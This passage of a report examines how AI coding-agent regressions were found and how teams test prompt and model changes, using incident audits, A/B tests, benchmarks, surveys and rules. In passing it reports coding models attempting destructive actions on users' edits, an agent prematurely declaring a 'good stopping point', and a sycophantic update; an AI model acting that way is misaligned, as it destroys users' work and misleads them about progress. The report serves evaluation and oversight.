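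The team also trained models to predict hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) from request details, including client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. This analysis gave some support to the result on older hardware. By itself it would have been weak evidence, because users whose requests went to older machines may have differed in ways that the data didn't record. The evaluations ran the same tasks on both kinds of machine, so differences between users couldn't explain their result. OpenAI removed the older hardware.

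A bigger problem came from a feature that worked as designed. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarise it, clears the context and continues from the summary. Codex did this in a growing share of sessions, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional summary in a session. Users could therefore get worse results from an unchanged version of Codex by keeping sessions open longer. Tests of separate short tasks would miss this, as would a canary that ended before its users changed their habits. OpenAI stopped the feature from summarising earlier summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

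Users also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's latency figures had improved. In a few of the sessions they submitted, the model was retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. Each request could be quick while the whole task took longer, so a team that measures only requests may wrongly dismiss the complaints.

A bug in Codex sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The fault was in the step that restricts which tokens the model may choose, to keep its output in a required format. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so by the 3/p rule, a canary would need at least 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

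Tibo concludes that the complaints came from changing use and smaller problems rather than a single large fault. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published how many complaints each problem accounted for, and the engineers had missed at least one fault.

### A fault only in the release build

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI merged a security measure that removed certain environment variables when Codex started. These variables tell programs where to find shared libraries. The measure reached users in version 0.43.0 on 1 October. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that commands run by the agent lost the variables too. Programs that needed special libraries for fast matrix arithmetic or graphics chips fell back to slower methods, usually without an error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

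Fitch timed one calculation at about 2.7 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it, an elevenfold difference. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work run on graphics chips, but gives no comparable timings. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked him for the investigation.

The fault was hard to find partly because Codex skipped the security measure in debug builds, the versions that developers use to look for faults, as the code removed by OpenAI's *fix* shows. An engineer who switched to a debug build therefore made the problem disappear. OpenAI had added the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The October evaluations covered client versions from before and after the change, but their tasks may not have used the affected libraries, or the evaluations may have recorded only whether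 the agent succeeded. A simple automated test that ran a command inside and outside Codex and compared the variables would have caught the fault.

Fitch, whose page is partly addressed to recruiters, writes that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks without finding a root cause. OpenAI says the team worked for about a week and found several. The fault Fitch describes can't explain the first complaints, which began two weeks before the faulty release, and it affected only people with particular library set-ups. It may explain some of the complaints about slow tasks, since the delays occurred on users' computers and OpenAI's server metrics would not include them.

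### Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed a GitHub issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) reports that the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. TechRadar (2026) quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

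*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) includes the figures credited to her and explains the method behind them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from the logs of an engineer named Ben, which cover 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The figures therefore seem to describe one very heavy user, and the other engineers' experience remains anecdotal.

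The simplest measure is the number of files the agent read per edit. An agent that reads related code and tests before changing anything should make fewer mistakes.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Anthropic's changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered, 4 March |
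| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Context bug released, 26 March |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Other counts moved in the same direction. The share of edits made to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the period that benvanik labels good, up to 12 February, to 33.7% between 8 and 23 March. The user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period, 5.9 times in mid-March and 11.4 times at the end. The baseline rests on much less data, though. Most of the January logs were lost, and the 6.2% represents 72 edits out of an implied total of about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 edits in the March period.

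Ben wrote a script that stopped the agent from ending its work with phrases such as "good stopping point". According to a widely repeated figure, the script fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and zero times before. The earlier count is zero because the script did not exist yet, so the figure is not a before-and-after measurement. Ben built the script in response to this behaviour and added phrases as incidents occurred. A fair comparison would require searching the older logs for the same phrases. The published breakdowns also don't match the total, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

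Benvanik infers that the agent got worse because it was reasoning less. Each block of reasoning in Claude Code's logs has a signature. Over 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the signature's length correlated at 0.97 with the length of the text, so it can be used to estimate how much the model reasoned when the text is hidden. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in early March.

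Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning text between 5 and 12 March. The estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen by three quarters before the text disappeared, and was slightly higher (about 600 characters) once all of it was hidden. benvanik calls the match between the text's disappearance and the drop in quality precise, but these estimates don't support a link between the two. Hiding the reasoning may have made users more suspicious without making the model reason any less.

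The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy times is weaker still. After 8 March, the highest hourly median signature length was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. But without two early-morning hours that had only 13 and 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

The user's work also changed a great deal. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. With more agents to supervise, he might interrupt them more often even if each was as good as before. Benvanik acknowledges this but still attributes a large part of an 80-fold rise in API requests to wasted work. The 80-fold figure can't be right, because the logs for February contain 1,498 requests and 5,608 user prompts, and each prompt needs at least one request.

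Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the audit's findings for March, since both the lower default effort and the context bug left the agent with less reasoning to work from. InfoQ matched Laurenzo's symptoms to all three of Anthropic's causes, but the length limits took effect on 16 April, after her data ended, and the context bug overlapped with only the last week of it. Most of the fall in reads per edit came in February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's account does not explain it.

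Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, so the new model is an obvious possible cause, but the audit doesn't separate sessions by model. On Hacker News, one user replying to Boris Cherny (bcherny) took him to be admitting that adaptive reasoning, which lets the model decide how much to think, sometimes allocated too little. Another complained that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's issue and blamed the thinking summaries. Neither side published a comparison of the old and new models on the same tasks with the effort fixed, which would help more than any other experiment.

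Some of the audit's measures would work well in a soak period, despite the faults in its design. Benvanik suggests that Anthropic monitor phrases like those in the script across its users as an early warning. A program can also count reads, edits and interruptions without anyone opening a conversation. If the company compared these counts between a canary group and a control group during the same week, a change in one person's workload would no longer affect the comparison much.

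### Live A/B tests

Random assignment avoids most of the audit's problems because both groups then contain a similar mix of users and projects. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor used random assignment to test a search tool in its coding agent, in effect running an ablation on live traffic. Semantic search finds code by meaning, so the agent can look for where a program handles logins without knowing the function's name. Both groups had the same model and ordinary text search, but only one also had semantic search.

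Before the live test, Cursor compared the two set-ups on questions about codebases with known answers. Semantic search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, with gains ranging from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. The live effects were much smaller. The share of the agent's code that stayed in users' projects rose by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without semantic search, users sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction. Jain attributes the smaller effects to many live requests not needing search.

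Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative changes, but outsiders can still estimate how large such a test has to be. Suppose that users keep the code from 80% of sessions and that the changes are in percentage points. Detecting a change of 0.3 points with 80% power then takes about 277,000 sessions in each group, and detecting a change of 2.6 points takes about 3,500. If a canary gets 2,000 sessions a day and a quarter of them involve large projects, detecting the smaller change across all sessions takes 139 days, while detecting the larger one in large projects alone takes seven. A team should therefore decide in advance which users a change is most likely to affect, and analyse them separately.

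Even a large test can measure the wrong thing. Code can stay in a project because it is good or because nobody has found its faults yet. An agent that avoids difficult changes may have a higher share of its code kept than one that attempts them. Follow-up requests fall when the agent gets things right the first time, but also when users give up and do the work themselves.

User retention has similar problems. Someone whose employer pays for one coding agent will probably keep using it even if it gets worse, and may send more requests to fix what it broke. Heavy users who leave drop out of later averages, which can make the remaining users look more satisfied. Thumbs-up ratings come only from people who choose to vote. They also measure approval, which is how GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in its A/B test.

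Users' expectations distort all of these signals. A developer of a consumer product wrote in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage (2026) that he had several times announced an improvement that had not reached users, who immediately praised the return of the missing performance. He also said that his heaviest users always report a decline, even when all his statistics show otherwise. But he added that complaints were sometimes justified because he had damaged the harness by accident, and that he took longer to find out because the complaints were constant.

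Random assignment protects against this only if users don't know which version they have. An announcement at the start of a gradual rollout, or a visible version number, can make the canary group look for improvements or faults that the control group doesn't. Distrust can have the same effect. Users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints about Claude Code, and users who feel that way may see an ordinary failure as further proof of a problem.

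Most of these measures rely on the assumption that people react to failure in the same way. One participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed counting swear words in users' prompts, and another replied that he swears at Claude all the time anyway. Comparing each person's rate of swearing with their own earlier rate would account for such differences, provided their work hadn't changed.

### Daily benchmarks by outsiders

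A customer can't run an A/B test on somebody else's product, but can give it the same tasks every day. MarginLab does this with Claude Code. It runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro in the ordinary command-line program, so it tests the model, prompt, default settings and harness together. It then combines the results by week and month. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, these are the changes it needs to see before it calls a difference significant at the 5% level:

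| Tasks run | Change needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 |

With these limits, a real loss of 3 points would set off a daily alarm for lower quality only about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% when quality has not changed. The four-week figure would reveal the same loss about 72% of the time, but by then customers would have had the worse product for a month.

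Testing every day at the 5% level also produces about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent losses. A sequential test would control the false alarm rate better. The limits appear to assume that the normal pass rate is known exactly. If MarginLab estimated it from another 1,400 runs, the four-week limit would rise to about 3.3 points.

In early 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month, which would exceed even the stricter limit. A co-author of the original SWE-bench replied that much of the movement could be noise, some of it from overloaded servers. He said he would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. That is 30 to 60 times as many runs, which would lower the daily limit to about 2 points but make the tracker much more expensive.

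The tracker's chance of detecting Anthropic's three faults of March and April would have depended partly on how long each lasted. The length limits were in place for four days, in which the tracker would have run 200 tasks. With that many tasks, a drop would have to be about 7 points to count as significant, and Anthropic's own tests found a drop of 3%. The lower default effort lasted for 34 days, long enough for the tracker to detect a loss of 3 or 4 points if the benchmark was sensitive to effort. The tracker would have missed the context bug unless its sessions sat idle for an hour.

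The tracker also records tool calls, tokens and running time, which can help locate a fault. If the agent makes more tool calls for the same pass rate, it may be struggling. If it takes longer without using more tokens, the servers or the tools are the more likely cause. On some tasks, these figures vary less than pass/fail results, so they can reveal a change sooner.

Some problems remain however many tasks a tracker runs. If it has only one account and a company releases a change to 5% of users, the tracker has a 95% chance of missing it. A company could also recognise a known tester's account and give it better service. Another participant in the discussion suggested adding tests from accounts that the company can't identify, like mystery shoppers in stores. A lower score isn't always a loss for customers, because a company may have changed its prompt to suit everyday work better and a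 benchmark less well.

### Detecting any change in an API

Developers who build on another company's model can test whether its answers have changed at all, which is easier than testing whether they have got worse. They choose a prompt that the model answers with varied short replies and save several hundred of them. Later they collect the same number of replies to that prompt and compare the two sets.

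A permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance. The tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two equal groups, measures how much the groups differ, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ at least as much as the original sets did, the tester flags a change. When nothing has changed and the replies are independent, this gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever measure of difference the tester chose beforehand.

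Suppose the model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question half the time, and an update raises this to 60%. The sample-size formula gives about 380 replies before the update and 380 after it for 80% power. If the update raises the rate only to 55%, the test needs about 1,560 on each side. A question that the model answers "yes" 99.9% of the time is much less informative, because a small change in the model's weights will probably not alter the answer. For a test that runs every day, a stricter significance level of 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about one every three years and require a little over twice as many replies. Each reply is one word, so a thousand can cost less than a single long coding task.

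A test this sensitive will also detect harmless changes, such as a move to different chips. While investigating Codex, OpenAI engineers compared the exact tokens sent to the model over several months and saw that the software had started adding two extra line breaks around the description of the tools. After further analysis, they found no effect on performance. Finding the difference was still useful because it gave the team a specific change to evaluate.

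Running this test alongside a daily benchmark can show which layer has changed. Anthropic's faults in March and April did not affect the API, so a customer running both tests might have seen the agent's score fall while the API's replies stayed the same. The customer could then have looked for the cause in the prompt, the settings or the harness.

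## What developers report doing, and what rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more staff, traffic and computing power than most companies that build on language models. In surveys and interviews, most other developers say they rely on people to check the answers. Many have no fixed set of tasks to rerun after a change.

### Surveys of practitioners

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley, IBM Research, Stanford and other institutions. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents already in production or on trial with users. Only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, of whom 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used rule-based checks.

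With 31 answers, the 95% interval for the 74% who reported human review is about 57% to 86%. This interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited people through their own events and professional networks. The 74% also includes review during live use as well as testing before release. For example, it counts engineers who decide whether to carry out a repair proposed by an agent. An engineer doing this can stop one bad answer, but may not notice that a recent prompt edit made bad answers more common.

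Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system instead of evaluation before release. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted each client's configuration by hand. Some teams had good reasons for working this way. Two needed months to collect and label data, and the developers of an insurance agent learned of its mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals. A shared test set may not be possible where each client has its own tools.

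Pan and colleagues also found that switching to a better model can break a working agent, because developers fit the prompts and harness to the old model's behavior. One team kept older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. That avoids the regression for a while, but the team still has to test the new model before the provider retires the old one.

A large company doesn't necessarily test more systematically. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Microsoft researchers emailed 12,878 of the company's employees and got 332 responses, 182 of them about work on language-model features. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 36.3% in that study had proper evaluation mechanisms and that manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort. The response rate was below 3% and the survey is two years old, so these figures may not describe Microsoft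 today.

*Results-Actionability Gap*, a Copenhagen-led study, draws on interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 practitioners, most of whom built on models accessed through an API. Some collected plenty of evaluation data but couldn't use it to improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model. An ablation addresses this problem. For example, a team could change the prompt while holding the retrieved documents fixed, then do the reverse.

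*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews in which practitioners described making a small prompt change and then reading a handful of outputs to get a sense of its effect. They kept formal benchmarks for when they needed more confidence or had to justify a change to others. Van der Maden and colleagues defend such informal "vibe checks" as a necessary response to unpredictable software rather than a sign of bad practice. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o when the measurements looked good. But vibe checks work best for large or strange faults. If a change makes an extra 3% of answers fail, someone who reads ten answers has a 74% chance of seeing none of the extra failures.

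These figures show which methods people use, but not how many teams repeat their evaluations for every change, test each affected model separately, remove prompt lines one at a time or hold a release at a small share of users for a set period. This evidence is therefore not enough to estimate the percentage of teams that use all three safeguards.

### Prompt edits in public code

Public code repositories record each edit, so they can be used to check what developers say in surveys. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects up to August 2024. Developers save edits in batches called commits, each with a short message. Of the 931 commit messages studied, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, but 142 of those used only a general phrase such as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all the messages, included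 specific information about the change.

The researchers tried to rerun prompts from before and after documented edits in 101 projects, and succeeded in seven that had suitable test cases or example inputs. The other 94 may have had private tests, and some prompts needed databases or user inputs that the researchers couldn't reconstruct. Still, a new contributor to one of those projects would have had the same difficulty testing an edit.

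About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt were part of work on new features. This figure is rough because a language model classified the commits using a method with a reported accuracy of 51%. When a commit changes both code and a prompt, comparing the product before and after it can't separate their effects. Developers added material to prompts more than three times as often as they removed it (30.1% of changes against 8.8%). Regular ablation would probably lead to more deletions, because it identifies lines that no longer help.

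People can find some faults without using a model. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that had made a prompt contradict itself. In one, a developer reduced the size of the code chunks requested from 400 lines to 150, but left a later line asking for "the next 400 lines". A careful reader could catch this in a minute. An automated check would need human review, since the language model used for the first pass had flagged 205 edits, of which the researchers confirmed only those 15.

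More recent projects look better tested. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agents that had at least 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in May 2026:

| Tests found in the repository | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
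| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The conventional tests check things like whether a setting is saved or a file operation returns the right result. They can all pass after an edit that makes the agent careless, so the third row is closer to the evaluations this report covers. Dai and colleagues recorded whether such tests existed, but a project may keep an evaluation script that nobody has run for a year. The rise from seven usable projects in 101 to 78 in 157 doesn't establish a trend, because the two studies chose different kinds of project and counted different things.

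### Published testing procedures

Anthropic gives its customers a procedure for testing changes to the files that steer Claude Code. A team collects 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and writes down what counts as an acceptable result for each. Continuous integration, a system that automatically checks proposed changes to a project, runs these tests every night and whenever someone edits CLAUDE.md, skills (the agent's reusable instructions) or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in its work). If the pass rate drops, someone reviews the edit before it is merged. After each incident in live use, the responsible team adds an evaluation that would have caught it.

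In Anthropic's worked example, an insurer's website shows customers the status of their claims. One line in CLAUDE.md forbids the agent to log the full response, which can contain personal data. A developer who wants to shorten the file deletes that line, reasoning that a skill and a hook already keep any field tagged as personal out of the logs. The suite then tests the agent on adding logging to the status page. The agent logs the whole response, and the policy script passes because none of the fields is tagged. A separate check finds a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field, and the developer restores the line.

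This one-line ablation shows why apparent redundancy is a poor reason to delete an instruction. In the procedure, each task starts from the code as it stood before the original work, and the program removes the evaluation files from the agent's copy so that the agent can't read its own tests. Grading uses a copy made before the run. Anthropic warns against using a setting that makes Claude Code start faster, because it would also skip the files under test.

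A suite this small works well for checking definite rules but can't reliably measure a slight loss of quality. With 50 tasks, 10% of which switch between passing and failing from one version to the next, a paired test would detect a 3-point loss only about one time in ten. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and says mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

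The example also sets a very strict pass mark, blocking a change if any task fails. If the agent has a 98% chance of passing each task, a harmless edit will fail a suite of 20 tasks about a third of the time and a suite of 50 almost two thirds of the time. Anthropic notes that a team may set a lower threshold. A team could also rerun each failed task once and block the edit only if the task fails again, which would reduce the share of harmless edits blocked by the 50-task suite to about 2%. But this would let through three quarters of the edits that make one task fail half the time, so it is better suited to catching faults that occur on nearly every run.

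The workflow installs the latest version of Claude Code and doesn't name a model, so the nightly run can detect a regression from Anthropic even if the customer has changed nothing. A failure after the customer's edit might also be due to a change by Anthropic. The customer can find out which change caused it by running the old configuration on the same version and model. A customer whose staff use several models needs to repeat the suite on each.

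OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes Production Benchmarks, a standing test made up of challenging examples based on production data. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, after its older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated one model from the next. The main score is the share of answers that don't break the company's content policies. Like the hard prompts in the replay study, these cases don't measure how often ordinary users will see a violation.

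The same document describes how OpenAI turned an incident into a test. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving them alone, and created an evaluation of whether it preserved the user's work. OpenAI also reported that the new model was less resistant than its predecessor to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). OpenAI accepted this decline because it didn't intend the model for general conversation. Readers can see that decision because the benchmark was published, but OpenAI still decides how large a drop should block a release.

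Both companies also use new versions internally first. Anthropic initially made quick changes to Claude Code based on feedback from staff and outside users. It added evaluations later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for behaviors such as over-engineering. Anthropic's guidance sets no minimum length for internal use. Teams at smaller developers told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to employees first because mistakes had milder consequences there and experts were nearby.

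None of this guidance shows whether Anthropic has kept its April promises. The CI procedure covers customers' files, and the general guide contains no results for particular edits to Claude Code's system prompt. A dated log would be better evidence, and could list the models tested for each edit, the evaluations whose scores changed, the lines ablated and the length of any soak period. A few months without a public scandal would be much weaker evidence, because the faults of March 2026 took weeks to identify even though thousands of people complained.

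### Legal duties when a model changes

The main rules for advanced AI models concern severe harm, so a change can make a coding agent noticeably worse without triggering any of them.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and focuses on risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A developer that signs it writes a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined that explanation. Further training, access to new tools and more computation per answer can do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before release.

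The code therefore covers some changes to the harness and default settings as well as the weights. A system-prompt edit could qualify if, for example, it removed an important safeguard, but Anthropic's length limits almost certainly would not. Anthropic's lower effort setting is hard to classify because the code focuses on added capability, and this change reduced capability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This gives each large company considerable control over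 which changes require a report. Editing a prompt doesn't change the trained model, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification unless the company's own framework includes it. The law doesn't require ablations or soak periods.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much more detail, but only for medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

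The plan also needs an impact assessment. FDA guidance recommends comparing the device with each change to the unchanged device, then considering how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Of the three sets of rules, this comes closest to requiring an ablation and a check for interactions. The rules could cover a prompt edit if the prompt is part of a device, such as software that uses a language model to interpret a scan. They don't cover ordinary chatbots or coding agents.

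### The cost of gates and the replies

A gate delays good changes as well as bad ones. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with AI, argues that many teams have kept their old approval gates, reviews and handoffs although agents now write code much faster, and that this stalls productivity gains. Anthropic sells such an agent, and the playbook's argument concerns software in general. The argument is compatible with Anthropic's advice on CI, where an automatic test replaces much of the waiting, although Anthropic still requires the team that owns a configuration to approve changes to it.

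Cost is a serious objection to the broadest tests. Running a 50-task suite on three models costs between $1.50 and $150 for each version. The programme of 20 evaluations costed earlier needs about 770 times as many runs on the same models, so at the same price per run it costs about 770 times as much. Line-by-line ablation is expensive too, because a 40-line prompt needs 41 versions, and testing each on 860 tasks takes about 35,000 runs per model. A new model may also arrive before the team has used the results. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about two months after Opus 4.6.

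If a company changes its prompt every week and soaks each change for ten days, as in the invented example at the start, changes will queue up, because soaking a year's changes one at a time would take 520 days. The company could combine several edits in one release, but it would then need an ablation whenever the release went wrong. A company with enough traffic could instead test several changes at once by assigning users to each change independently at random. Some users would then receive two changes together, so the company could also look for interactions between them.

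The usual reply is to test in proportion to risk. A spelling correction gets the small suite, while a new default effort setting gets the broad evaluations and a long soak. But people have to judge the risk before they have the results, as they did with Claude Code's context bug. It would be safer to set the level of testing using facts that a program can check: whether the text sent to the model has changed, whether the model gets less room to reason, and how many users will receive the change.

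Researchers are also trying to learn more from fewer tests. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares fourteen ways to choose a subset of tasks, including random choice, on ten agent benchmarks. The methods use the task descriptions and related information, so a developer doesn't have to run the agent first. *CASPER* (2026) instead orders groups of tests according to the change being tested. One edit in its experiments told a coding agent to submit only after finishing all its reading, editing and testing. The agent did no better at resolving software issues, even though the instruction sounds helpful.

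Choosing tests by what a change is supposed to affect helps find expected failures early, but using that choice to skip the other tests is risky. Someone selecting tests for Anthropic's length limits would naturally have picked ones about concision and communication, but the limits damaged coding. A team could run the most closely related tests first, stop if they fail, and continue with a random sample of the others if they pass.

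Good evaluations can also shorten the wait before release. A session summary on Anthropic's website describes how a team with a slide-making agent replays real projects after a model change and gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Anthropic claims that teams with evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing. Both claims come from people with something to promote, and neither includes a controlled comparison. It is still plausible that evaluations save time, because a team without them has to check by hand what still works after each change.

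Teams can also test every change without making every test a condition of release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes a cycle in which a team defines what it needs, tests the system, diagnoses the failures and fixes them. Each prompt change or model update starts a new round of testing, but the paper describes the process as "continuous rather than gated" and puts more weight on why a case failed than on the total score. This works well for noisy scores, which would otherwise block many harmless edits. A team has little reason to leave diagnosis until after release when the rule is definite, such as keeping customers' phone numbers out of logs.

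Urgent repairs need a separate release process. If Anthropic had required the same ten-day soak before withdrawing its length limits, they would have stayed in place for 14 days instead of four. Engineers can usually restore a version that has already passed its tests at once. This carries some risk because the surrounding software may have changed, so they still need to check quickly that the old version runs. New text, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, needs more caution.

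A company could release an emergency edit after the small suite, run the broad evaluations over the next day, and have the edit expire unless it passes them. It should also count how often teams use this path. If half of all changes are emergencies, the ordinary checks are probably too slow, or people have learned to avoid them.
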